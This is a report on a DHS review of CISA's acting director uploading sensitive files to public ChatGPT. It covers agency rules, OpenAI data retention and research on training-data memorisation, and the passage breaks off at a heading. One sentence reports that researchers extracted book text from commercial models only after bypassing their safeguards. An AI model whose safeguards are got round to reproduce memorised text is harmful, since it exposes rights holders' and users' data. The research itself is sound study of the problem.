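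The duty to report covers suspected compromises, so it doesn't depend on proof that an outsider read the file. It would have applied to the analysts who handled the alerts, and to Gottumukkala if he realised what he had sent.

The local security official or another designated person conducts an inquiry "at the request of the originator", not automatically. DHS required the inquiry to determine the "cause and affect" (presumably a slip for "effect") of the incident and to decide whether administrative or disciplinary action is appropriate.

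This procedure works badly when the person under scrutiny runs the agency. The originator of a CISA contracting document and the local security official were most likely both Gottumukkala's subordinates. A junior contracting officer would have needed some courage to request an inquiry into the acting director. The directive allows someone else to conduct the inquiry, so the department could bring in officials from outside CISA. Politico's sources say that senior DHS officials did take part.

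The directive has no scale of penalties. It warns staff that they may face administrative or disciplinary action for divulging information without authority, and it requires supervisors to take "appropriate corrective actions" when violations occur. Politico described penalties ranging from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. A clearance depends partly on whether a person can be trusted to follow the rules for protected information, so a person can lose it for mishandling documents that don't require a clearance to read. That would be a severe penalty for the head of CISA, who needs access to classified intelligence about cyber threats.

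If any of the files contained CUI, a second set of rules applied. In a notice of 2 September 2026, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that federal regulations require them to have a process for reporting and investigating misuse of CUI. Penalties depend on the law that protects the information and on the agency head's ordinary powers over staff. Agencies must also include misuse in their annual reports to ISOO. These regulations were already in force at the time of the uploads, more than a year before the notice.

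DHS is stricter with the companies it hires. DHS's *Homeland Security Acquisition Regulation; Safeguarding of Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) requires contractors and subcontractors to report known or suspected incidents to the department. The final rule also requires them to keep captured network traffic and other monitoring data for 180 days, up from 90 in the version DHS proposed in 2017. A contractor who put CUI from a DHS contract into public ChatGPT would probably have had to report it to the department.

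### How this differs from a classified damage assessment

Press accounts sometimes call the DHS review a "damage assessment", a term that has a more specific meaning when the information is classified. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires agency heads to set up procedures for investigating any loss, possible compromise or unauthorised disclosure of classified material. One purpose of these investigations is "to ascertain the degree of damage to national security".

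The same regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Loss, possible compromise or unauthorized disclosure* in its January 2025 form, also requires an agency to consult its lawyers before taking any formal action more serious than a reprimand, and to coordinate with the Department of Justice if it is considering a criminal prosecution. A separate rule for the White House science office, eCFR's *Loss or possible compromise*, shows how the process can start. The security officer notifies the agency that originated the information so that a damage assessment can follow.

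An official classifies information only after deciding that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, so people assessing a leak of classified documents can start by checking whether that damage occurred. An FOUO marking doesn't involve that judgment. Exposing an FOUO document might give a bidder an unfair advantage or breach somebody's privacy without affecting national security.

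The 2004 directive also does not require the people who carry out a FOUO inquiry to produce a written report, make a finding about national security or notify anyone outside DHS. The department could therefore have followed all its FOUO rules and still have no document resembling a formal damage assessment.

Neither set of rules deals in much detail with getting the information back. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers this under "information spillage" (control IR-9), its term for information that ends up on a system not authorised to handle it. The control has six main steps:

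1. Make particular people responsible for the response.
2. Identify the information involved.
3. Alert the right staff through a channel that the spill has not affected.
4. Isolate the contaminated system.
5. Remove the information from it.
6. Find any other systems that the information has reached.

Agencies can add further steps. They also choose which of NIST's controls to apply, so the catalogue alone does not show that CISA had adopted this one. The procedure is easiest to follow when a sensitive file lands on the wrong government computer, which technicians can disconnect and wipe. With public ChatGPT, the contaminated system belongs to OpenAI. CISA could have told Gottumukkala to delete his chats and asked the company to erase its copies, but its technicians could not have searched OpenAI's servers to confirm the files were gone.

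## What did the DHS review examine, and what did it conclude?

The public does not know what the review concluded, or even whether it has finished. Politico wrote that the conclusion was unclear, and CISA's spokesperson declined to tell Ars Technica whether the inquiry had ended.

Almost everything else the public knows about the review comes from a few paragraphs of Politico's article. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has the full text under the title *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026). The article came out in January 2026 but refers to "this May" and "this August", so Politico may have written parts of it in 2025. If so, some officials may have spoken while the review was still under way, which could explain why they gave no result.

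### What the reviewers wanted to know

Two of Politico's four sources said that senior DHS officials led an internal review to assess whether the uploads had harmed government security. That purpose does not cover whether Gottumukkala broke the rules, whether anyone should have given him access to ChatGPT, or whether the monitoring software should have stopped him. It may not cover harm to private companies either, such as a supplier whose prices had leaked. So the reviewers could honestly have found no harm to security without examining most of the affair.

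The review may have covered more than that. One official said that Joseph Mazzara, then DHS's acting general counsel, was involved in assessing potential harm "to the department", which could include legal trouble over confidential bids. But the wording comes from Politico, not a DHS document, and the reporter may not have intended any difference between the two phrases.

Politico did not say whether this review was the inquiry into cause and discipline that DHS's FOUO rules provide for. DHS may have considered harm and discipline together, considered them separately, or never got to discipline.

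### Who took part

The evidence for each part of the response varies, and the best-attested part took place inside CISA, not at DHS headquarters.

| What happened | Officials who described it | Purpose, according to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Senior DHS officials led a review | Two | To assess any harm to government security |
| Gottumukkala spoke with senior DHS officials | Two | To go over what he had uploaded |
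| Mazzara took part | One | To assess potential harm to the department |
| Antoine McCord, DHS's chief information officer, took part | One (a different official) | Same effort; his role was not described |
| Gottumukkala met Robert Costello and Spencer Fisher at CISA in August | Four | To discuss the incident and the proper handling of FOUO material |

The official who named Mazzara clearly had a low opinion of Gottumukkala, and also accused him of forcing CISA to give him ChatGPT and then abusing it. Still, the official is unlikely to have invented a lawyer's involvement, because it does little to make Gottumukkala look worse and DHS could easily check it. The claim about McCord is also plausible, because a department worried about files on an outside server would want technical as well as legal advice. However, neither claim corroborates the other.

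Politico did not say which senior officials went through the uploads with Gottumukkala or how many times they spoke. In his February letter to Gottumukkala, Grassley described the conversation as part of the review. That is a reasonable reading, but Politico did not say so explicitly, and the conversation could have come before the review began.

The reviewers had good reason to talk to Gottumukkala, because a security alert may record a file's name and the rule it matched without keeping a copy of the file. He could have opened his ChatGPT history and shown them the documents and anything he had typed. His questions could also have been sensitive, for example if he had asked the chatbot to compare two bids.

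Gottumukkala's August meetings with Costello, CISA's chief information officer, and Fisher, its chief counsel, had a different purpose. Both men worked for him, so they could explain the rules but could hardly discipline him. A discussion of "proper handling" sounds more like guidance than an investigation. Retraining is one possible penalty, but nobody described these meetings as a penalty.

### What no source reports

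Four things that might be expected after an incident like this are missing from every published account:

- A written report. Grassley asked for an unredacted copy of the review, but his request does not show that a document existed.
- Any contact with OpenAI, whether to ask for the files to be deleted or to find out who could have seen them.
- A disciplinary decision, including a decision to take no action.
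- An investigator from outside the chain of command, such as the DHS inspector general, whose office audits and investigates the department.

Some of these things may have happened without becoming public. For instance, a DHS lawyer could have sent OpenAI a request in a single email.

Gottumukkala's later career does not show what the review concluded. He continued to run CISA for about six months after the alerts. In late February 2026, DHS moved him to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation. A senior DHS official told Nextgov/FCW that he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task", and the department gave no disciplinary reason for the move. He may have been quietly removed because of the uploads, but the criticism he had attracted over the polygraph and Costello could also explain the move, as could the Trump administration's wider changes to the department's leadership.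 The following week, President Trump announced that Noem would leave DHS.

In March 2026, DHS dropped a separate investigation into seven CISA staffers who had helped arrange the polygraph that Gottumukkala failed. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "the investigation has concluded, and this matter has been handled internally". That statement referred to the staffers, whom DHS cleared, and not to the ChatGPT uploads. Politico's story on their return, reposted as *CISA drops probe into failed polygraph test opened by former chief* (2026), mentions the uploads in passing and gives no result for the review.

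### Reviewing the head of the agency

Gottumukkala ran the agency whose sensors had flagged his uploads, which had some advantages for the reviewers. He knew what he had uploaded and why, and he could tell CISA's staff to cooperate. The employees who ran the sensors were also well placed to interpret the alerts, because CISA does this kind of work for the rest of the government.

The disadvantages are more serious. The people holding the alert records, the web logs and the paperwork for the acting director's ChatGPT exception worked for him and would have to keep working for him afterwards. Costello's position was particularly awkward because a full inquiry would have examined how his own office handled the request for ChatGPT, which made him a witness with a stake in the outcome.

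CISA's staff had also recently seen what could happen to people who got involved in the acting director's security problems. On 1 August 2025, DHS began suspending the security clearances of the staff who had arranged the polygraph, and on 4 August it put them on leave. One official dated several of the ChatGPT alerts to around the same week. *CISA drops probe into failed polygraph test opened by former chief* reports that those suspended included CISA's chief security officer. The local security official who should receive reports of FOUO exposures was probably that officer or someone in the same office, so the agency may have lost the person best placed to start an inquiry when it needed one.

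Moving the review up to DHS partly solved this problem because Mazzara and McCord did not work for Gottumukkala. Their boss, however, was Noem, who had employed him in South Dakota and later chosen him for CISA. The general counsel's office may also have had a conflicting role. Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA’s acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026) reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said in January that he thought the office was handling the polygraph investigation. If he was right, the same office helped assess Gottumukkala's uploads while investigating employees accused of misleading him.

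None of this shows that anyone distorted the review, and no source says that Gottumukkala interfered with it. Automatic records are harder to distort than testimony, so the result would be much weaker if the reviewers mainly relied on his own account of the uploads than if they obtained the logs directly and compared them with his ChatGPT history. Politico's sources described the conversation but did not say what the reviewers checked it against.

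Publishing the review would also help, even without an independent investigator. In May 2026 journalists reported that a CISA contractor had left passwords and cloud keys in a public folder on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. CISA reviewed that leak itself and published its analysis under the names of its acting chief information officer and acting chief information security officer. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported the analysis alongside the account of Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, who said that CISA had ignored nine automated alerts about the exposed credentials, so readers could compare the two versions. They cannot do the same for the ChatGPT uploads, because DHS has not published a review and no outside researcher is known to have seen the files.

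### The attempt to remove Costello

In January 2026 Gottumukkala tried to remove Costello, one of the people he had met about the uploads. On Thursday 15 January, Costello received a "management-directed reassignment", which gave him about a week to move to another part of DHS or resign. TechRepublic, following an earlier Politico story, reports that three officials said Gottumukkala had directly approved it. Other political appointees had not been told and objected angrily, including Nick Andersen, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division and would replace Gottumukkala the following month. DHS headquarters stopped the transfer the next day, Friday.

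This episode is better supported than most of the ChatGPT affair because Nextgov/FCW separately confirmed the cancelled transfer with people familiar with it, according to Government Executive. The reason for the transfer is disputed. Two of the three officials mentioned friction over policy, on which Costello often pushed back, and two mentioned disagreements about contracts.

McCarthy said that DHS headquarters makes senior personnel decisions and that no individual makes them alone "or on a whim". That comes close to denying that Gottumukkala had a personal motive, but it is hard to reconcile with headquarters stopping the transfer a day later, unless different people there disagreed. Gottumukkala was vaguer when Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked him about it on 21 January. He said such decisions "are not made in a vacuum" and happen at the highest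 levels, but did not directly address his own motives. MeriTalk's *CISA drops probe into officials over polygraph dispute* reports that he neither confirmed nor denied trying to remove Costello.

Costello left soon afterwards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Gottumukkala finally succeeded in removing him in late February, hours before losing his own post. But CyberScoop's *CISA CIO Robert Costello exits agency* reports "conflicting accounts" of whether Gottumukkala had tried to force him out. It says that Costello received orders for a possible transfer, then announced the next week that he was leaving the government.

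No source connects the attempts to move Costello with the review. One might suspect a link because he knew about the uploads, his office handled the request for ChatGPT, and he had argued with Gottumukkala about contracts, which were also the subject of the uploaded files. But the first attempt to move him came about five months after their August meetings, a long delay if the aim was to silence a witness, and the arguments over policy and contracts could explain it without ChatGPT. Removing him would not have erased the security logs, although it might have made it harder for a later investigator to get a full explanation of them.

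### Mistakes in later accounts

Several later articles give details of the review that Politico did not report, most often a count of the files. Pandagle (2026), in *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims*, wrote two days after Politico's story that an internal audit had flagged "at least four" documents. Freestone repeated the number in September. Politico's sources were four officials, and somebody may have mistaken the number of officials for the number of documents. Politico also said that automated sensors, not an audit, had flagged the uploads.

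Pandagle also wrote that an investigation had confirmed that the files were not classified. This is a more serious mistake because it credits the review with a finding that Politico did not report. In Politico's account, the four officials said nothing was classified, and nobody attributed that conclusion to the reviewers. The reviewers may well have agreed, since the documents' markings would have been easy to check, but that is a guess.

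The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the officials "were not informed" of the final determination. Politico said only that the conclusion was not clear, whereas "final determination" implies that the review had finished and somebody had reached a decision. TechRepublic reported that the review was also meant to determine whether the uploads had violated departmental policies, but Politico mentioned only harm.

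The date of the uploads has also become more definite in later accounts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1360* dates the incident to 15 July 2025 to reflect uploads in mid-July, though it acknowledges that the exact dates are not public. Mid-July is when CISA says he last used ChatGPT, not a confirmed upload date.

DHS and CISA responded to the alerts about the ChatGPT uploads with the August meetings and the DHS review, though they may have acted too slowly or too gently. Valadon's complaint about ignored alerts concerned the GitHub leak, not the ChatGPT uploads.

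Politico reported in its original article on 27 January that Gottumukkala had tried to remove Costello "last week", but the attempt took place on 15 and 16 January, the week before that. This small error has no bearing on the review, but it is a reason to check the article's other dates.

### Why silence does not reveal the result

The reviewers may have found harm even though Gottumukkala kept his job for months and the officials who told a reporter about the uploads mentioned no damaging conclusion. The Secretary of Homeland Security supported him, which could have protected him whatever the reviewers found. The officials may not have known the result, particularly if only a few lawyers and senior managers had seen it. DHS's FOUO rules also did not require it to announce a harmful exposure.

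The opposite argument is that DHS would have announced a finding of no harm. After the GitHub leak, CISA's spokesperson quickly said there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised", a statement Grassley (2026) quoted in a letter that June. CISA offered no similar reassurance about ChatGPT. But by the time of the GitHub leak, the agency had a new acting director and journalists had already seen the exposed folder, so CISA had little reason to avoid the subject. Announcing that the ChatGPT uploads had done no harm would have meant confirming that they had happened, which McCarthy had avoided doing, and would have prompted requests for the evidence.

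A made-up calculation shows how little the silence adds. Suppose that the reviewers were equally likely to find harm or no harm. Suppose also that DHS would keep quiet 90% of the time after finding harm and 80% of the time after finding none. Given that it has kept quiet, the probability that it found harm is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Swapping the two rates gives 47%. Either way, the silence barely changes the original 50%, because a department that dislikes discussing internal security would probably say nothing in both cases. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the reviewers may not have finished, or may have been unable to establish what happened to the files once OpenAI had them.

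## How much harm could the uploads have done?

The possible harm depended on what was in the files and who could reach them on OpenAI's systems. Nobody has published the contents, but OpenAI's terms from the summer of 2025 give a fair idea of who had access. Under those terms, the most likely outcome is that no outsider ever read the files, though the worst possible outcome is much more harmful.

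### What happened to a file after upload

OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025) took effect on 27 June, before any reported date for the uploads. It includes disclosures for residents of US states, and the American version probably differed little. OpenAI counted uploaded files, prompts, images and audio as "Content", which it could use to train the models behind ChatGPT unless the user opted out. The company could also pass users' data to outside companies that provided services such as hosting, customer support and safety monitoring.

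*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six American AI companies as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and OpenAI was among those that kept some chats indefinitely. The paper's text lists OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded documents, but one of its tables marks the company's position as "Not Specified". OpenAI's June policy supports the text, because it treats files as Content. A right to train on uploaded files does not mean that OpenAI trained on these files.

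OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on* says that training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and that opting out affects only new conversations. If DHS made Gottumukkala switch training off before he began, his files should have stayed out of later models. Switching it off in August, after the alerts, would not have covered anything he had already sent.

A chat stayed in the user's account until the user deleted it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a deleted chat disappeared from the account at once, and OpenAI normally erased it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI may keep a chat it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and that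 a file ChatGPT has saved separately remains after the user deletes the chat. The rule about files may not have applied in 2025, when ChatGPT may have stored files differently.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

Deleting the chats that summer would probably not have erased them, because a court had ordered OpenAI to keep deleted conversations in The New York Times's copyright infringement suit against the company. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang imposed the order in May 2025 to learn whether users who had infringed copyright were especially likely to delete their chats.

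The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the obligation on 26 September 2025. If Gottumukkala had deleted a chat on 15 July, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 14 August. If he had deleted one on 7 August, the deadline would have been 6 September. Both deadlines fell before the obligation ended, so OpenAI would have had to keep either chat.

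OpenAI also had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data on requests from most of Europe. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing user data from April to September. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and only to meet legal obligations. Neither the company's statement nor the stipulation gives a date for deleting it.

The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The officials' phrase "public version" suggests that Gottumukkala used a consumer plan.

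It is less clear whether the order covered the uploaded files themselves. The stipulation refers to "output log data", which would naturally mean the text that ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI described the order more broadly, as a demand to retain "all user content". On the narrow reading, the company had to keep ChatGPT's summary of a contract but could delete the contract itself. DHS would still have had reason for concern, because a good summary of a bid would probably include the price.

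The order prolonged one risk but may have reduced another. OpenAI could not use the preserved copies for training, and deleting a chat still removed it from the account, where someone with a stolen password might have found it. The preserved copies could also have helped DHS work out what had left its network, though it would have needed a legal route to obtain them.

### Who could have read the files?

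A stolen account would have exposed the most, because anyone who obtained Gottumukkala's ChatGPT password and got past any second login check could have read his saved chats. The acting head of a cyber defence agency is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The risk lasted as long as the chats stayed in his account, and nobody has said whether or when he deleted them.

A breach of OpenAI could have had the same effect. In its dispute with the Times, OpenAI argued that keeping logs for longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach, according to The Decoder. The company had an interest in saying so, because it was trying to limit what it had to keep and hand over, but nobody can steal a chat that no longer exists. No published account reports that anyone stole these files.

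Some of OpenAI's own staff and contractors could also open users' chats. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's policies in May 2025 allowed human reviewers to read chats for model training. A December 2026 OpenAI help page lists four reasons for access: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models if the user has not opted out. OpenAI also says it logs all access to users' content. If it did this in 2025, it could have told DHS whether anybody had opened the files.

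A reviewer who came across a DHS contract would probably have had no use for it. People could also have read only a tiny fraction of the chats, since ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users that August. But outside workers do review chats in this industry. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors who checked chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying the users.

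Lawyers in the Times's copyright case against OpenAI might also have read the uploads. The Decoder reports that OpenAI offered the Times 20 million chat logs and that the newspaper wanted 120 million. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not give the preserved April–September data to the Times or the court "at this time", so a later order remained possible. Even then, a DHS contract would interest the lawyers only if it helped to show copyright infringement, and courts can restrict what lawyers do with evidence they receive.

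### Shared links and search engines

ChatGPT users can create a web link to a conversation, and in the summer of 2025, at almost exactly the time of the alerts, thousands of these conversations turned up in Google searches. On 5 August, Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI had removed the feature that made them searchable the week before, after a story in Fast Company.

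The feature did not expose ordinary chats. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box to let search engines find it. Stuckey accepted that the feature gave people too many chances to share by accident. Some users may have thought they were only making a link for a friend.

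The disputed date of the uploads matters because Gottumukkala could still have ticked the box in mid-July, but the option was gone by the first week of August. Even then, he could have created a private link. No source reports that he shared any conversation.

Other people's shared chats show what could have gone wrong. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes chats that a researcher copied before they disappeared from the search results. They included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. The same outlet's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* found that the Internet Archive had also saved shared conversations, so removing them from Google did not remove every copy. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026)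 reports a similar problem that July.

A shared ChatGPT link can spread even if it never appears in a search engine. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT shared links FAQ*, anyone who has the link can view the conversation and pass it on. If a recipient replies in the shared chat, ChatGPT saves a copy in that person's history, and the copy remains after the original user deletes the conversation.

### Could ChatGPT have told another user?

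Politico wrote that material uploaded to the public version of ChatGPT can help answer other users' prompts. That is true in a limited sense, but it could easily mislead readers about how the system works.

A chatbot can draw on a document in two ways. The first is retrieval, in which software searches a stored file for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which can then quote them exactly. ChatGPT does this with files a user uploads, but only for that user. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload* says the content is "only visible to you, and only within that specific thread". If another user had asked about CISA's contracts in August 2025, ChatGPT should not have searched Gottumukkala's files for the answer.

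During training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Training on a contract usually only makes the model slightly better at predicting how contracts are worded, and it doesn't add the contract to a folder that the finished model can search.

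Politico's statement is correct if OpenAI trained on the files, since a model that had learned from them would then answer other people's questions. The training would mostly improve the phrasing of those answers, not reveal CISA's secrets, and it would affect them only after OpenAI released a model trained on the files.

Sometimes, though, a model memorises a piece of text, meaning that it stores the text closely enough to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which happens only when the model produces the stored text. A model may have memorised passages that nobody has extracted, so failing to extract a document does not prove that the model lacks it.

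### Why repetition matters

Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and *Merlin* (2026) summarises the early research on this. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation to about a tenth. Later research found that near-copies also increase memorisation, at roughly 0.8 of the rate of exact copies.

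In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repetition directly. They added book extracts, biographies, chats and test questions to web text, each between 0 and 256 times, trained models on the result, and compared them with models that had not seen the added text. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the larger body of text, so memorisation depended on how common a passage was relative to the rest of the text. Timing also mattered. The finished model did not retain passages inserted only in the first quarter of training. Passages inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout.

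Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the 100 billion in their own dataset. A passage would therefore need to appear about 150 times in Llama 3's training data to be as common as a passage inserted once in theirs. OpenAI has not said how much text it uses, but one contract file would presumably be as rare in its training data as a single passage is in Llama 3's.

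Other results are less reassuring. The models with 8 billion weights memorised text after fewer repeats than the smaller ones did, and commercial models are probably much larger than either. A single copy of a test question improved the models' scores on some tests. OpenAI may also use conversations late in training, when the risk of memorisation is greater.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested a case closer to a private chat. It attached secret strings of tokens to conversations and included those conversations in a model's training data 1, 4 or 16 times. Leakage depended on the type of secret, and for one type it tended to increase as the secret grew from 1 token to 32. A long paragraph about a security weakness might therefore be easier to detect in a model than a single price, although random strings don't represent either well.

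### What researchers have extracted

The most striking results come from famous books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a book four commercial models would reproduce almost word for word. The tests ran between mid-August and mid-September 2025, weeks after the uploads. The highest shares of the first Harry Potter novel reproduced were 95.8% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% by Grok 3 and 4.0% by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 reproduced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

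These figures show that a company's safeguards do not always stop a model from reproducing memorised text. They give little evidence about whether a model would reproduce an obscure contract, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found another model had heavily memorised, and the internet contains many copies of and quotations from a famous novel. Even with these books, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

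Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied how often models reproduce training data when nobody is trying to extract a particular text. They used three models whose complete training data is public, so they could check every output against all of it. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The ranges cover the models and datasets tested.

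| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the matches in the third row came from documents other than the one being continued. The models correctly continued the document in question in only 1.0–2.2% of cases, and most of those documents appeared in the training data more than once. The row's rate of about one in ten is therefore not the chance that someone with the first lines of a contract would get the next ones.

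The high figure for outputs without a prompt came largely from computer code and coding exercises. Across the models, long matches were mostly material such as software licences and web page templates that appear repeatedly online. But Barmina and colleagues also found long passages that occurred only once in the training data, so text can resurface without being repeated there. Some of these passages may have been common templates with a word or two changed, which would make them less worrying.

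The study tested base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues caution that this training could make reproduction either more or less likely. None of these experiments measured the chance that ChatGPT would reproduce a file from one user's conversation, and OpenAI has published no such figure.

Recognising a leak is also difficult. Cooper explains that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before treating it as evidence of memorisation. He criticises a study that reported that models could reproduce up to 90% of some books after counting runs of only five words. In a federal contract, a phrase such as "the contractor shall provide all" would pass the five-word test without revealing anything.

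For contracts, even 37 words may not be enough. A standard clause can run to hundreds of words and appear in thousands of published documents, so a model could reproduce it without having been trained on CISA's file. To show that ChatGPT had leaked the file, someone would need a long passage from its output that appeared nowhere else but the file and that the user had not supplied in the prompt.

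The harmful part may be much shorter, such as "$9.8 million," which is only a few tokens long. A bidder who got that figure from ChatGPT could not tell whether it came from the uploads or was made up. That makes the leak less useful to the bidder, but also almost impossible for DHS to detect.

### Assessing a contract file, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an official uploads a 12-page file about a contract for network-monitoring software to a consumer ChatGPT account and asks for a summary. CISA has received two bids for the contract and has not yet chosen a supplier.

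The assessor begins with the contents, because a single FOUO marking can cover information of very different sensitivity.

| Part of the file | Who could gain from it | When it matters most | What DHS could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard legal clauses | Nobody, since they are already public | Never | Nothing |
| The two bidders' prices | Either bidder, or another competitor | Until the award, and to a lesser extent afterwards | Tell the bidders and perhaps ask for new bids |
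| Names and email addresses of the evaluators | A fraudster, or a supplier seeking influence | While they are working on the contract | Warn them |
| Names and versions of CISA's software | An attacker looking for known flaws | Until CISA updates or replaces the software | Update it and check for signs of intrusion |

Which parts were exposed would depend on how they got out. A stolen account would expose the entire file immediately and accurately. A shared link would expose the conversation, including ChatGPT's summary, which would probably feature the prices because the official wanted to compare the bids. An OpenAI reviewer might see the same material but would be less likely than a thief to exploit it.

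A later model would be most likely to reproduce the legal clauses, which it would also have seen in many other places. The most secret parts, the prices and software versions, might appear only in this file, so the model would be least likely to memorise them. The exception is sensitive text that staff copy from one file to the next. If someone uploaded 40 contracts that all contained the same description of CISA's network, a model would be more likely to memorise that description. Rewording it each time might not help much, because Wei and colleagues found that models could learn personal details from paraphrased biographies too.

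OpenAI's filters might not catch this information. In the March 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. A filter for personal information might remove the evaluators' names but leave the prices.

The delay before a model's release also limits the value of anything leaked through it. If CISA chose its supplier in September, a model released the following spring could no longer help anyone win that contract, though a competitor might still want the prices for the next one. A list of software versions could stay useful for longer if CISA was slow to update. But someone who stole the account could have seen the prices on the day they were uploaded.

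Some of the harm can be repaired. The official can delete the chat and any separately saved file, disable shared links, turn training off for the future and change the password. CISA can update its software and ask for new bids, although a new round would take time and might annoy suppliers who had done nothing wrong. Nobody can recall a copy that someone else has already made. OpenAI cannot simply delete one document from a finished model, because what the model learned from it is spread across the weights. In the summer of 2025, the preservation order would also have prevented OpenAI from erasing at least part of the conversation.

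Before reaching a conclusion, the assessor would want the following evidence:

- the files themselves, and everything the official typed
- the type of account, and the date of any change to its training setting
- a list of shared links, which a user can get by exporting the account's data
- the account's login history
- OpenAI's record of any staff or contractors who opened the conversation
- OpenAI's answer on whether it had selected the conversation for training

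The account holder could supply much of this in an afternoon, but the last two items would need OpenAI's cooperation. If the records showed no problem on any point, the assessor could reasonably conclude that nobody outside the government had read the file, with a small doubt about whether OpenAI had missed a breach. Doubt would be harder to remove if OpenAI had used the chat for training, because no number of harmless answers from a model can prove that it has memorised nothing.

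The assessor in this example should probably treat the prices as exposed anyway. CISA has not awarded the contract, and warning two bidders would do little harm compared with an unfair competition. If CISA had already awarded it, the software versions would be the more urgent concern.

### Does it matter if nobody read them?

There is a strong case that Gottumukkala's uploads did little harm. According to officials, none of the material was classified. The files were a tiny part of what people sent to ChatGPT that summer, and no one has reported a stolen account, a shared link or a passage resurfacing in a model. The evidence on memorisation also suggests that a model is unlikely to reproduce text that appears only once in its training data, particularly when nobody knows to look for it.

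The argument that the uploads were harmful does not depend on anyone having read the files. DHS limits FOUO material to people who need it for government work, and that limit does little if the department cannot tell who has a copy. After the upload, OpenAI and its contractors decided who could open the files, a judge in a copyright case decided how long the company had to keep some of the data, and DHS could not check either for itself. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites long retention periods and the preservation order as risks in their own right.

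The government stores large amounts of sensitive data with private companies under cloud contracts. These contracts can specify who may see the data and when the company must erase it, and can give the agency a right to inspect. A consumer account gives the agency none of those rights, even if the company behind it is careful. Because of this difference, applying this standard to consumer accounts doesn't require calling every cloud contract an exposure, which few people would do.

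A better objection is that some losses of control are more serious than others. Losing control of a project timetable for 30 days is minor, and an agency that treated it like the loss of a bidder's prices would waste effort and perhaps discourage staff from reporting mistakes. So even when the agency counts the upload itself as an exposure, it still matters what the file contained and how long control was lost.

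Both cases can be right. A supplier whose confidential prices were in one of the files might expect DHS to tell it about the upload, even if OpenAI's logs showed that nobody had opened the file.

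## How have public bodies reported on similar exposures?

The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state disaster recovery agency, told the public in October 2025 that a worker had put flood victims' data into ChatGPT. The Dutch city of Eindhoven reported uploads by its staff the same month. CISA published an analysis of a different kind of leak in July 2026. All three gave details that DHS has not given about Gottumukkala's uploads.

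### Flood victims' data in New South Wales

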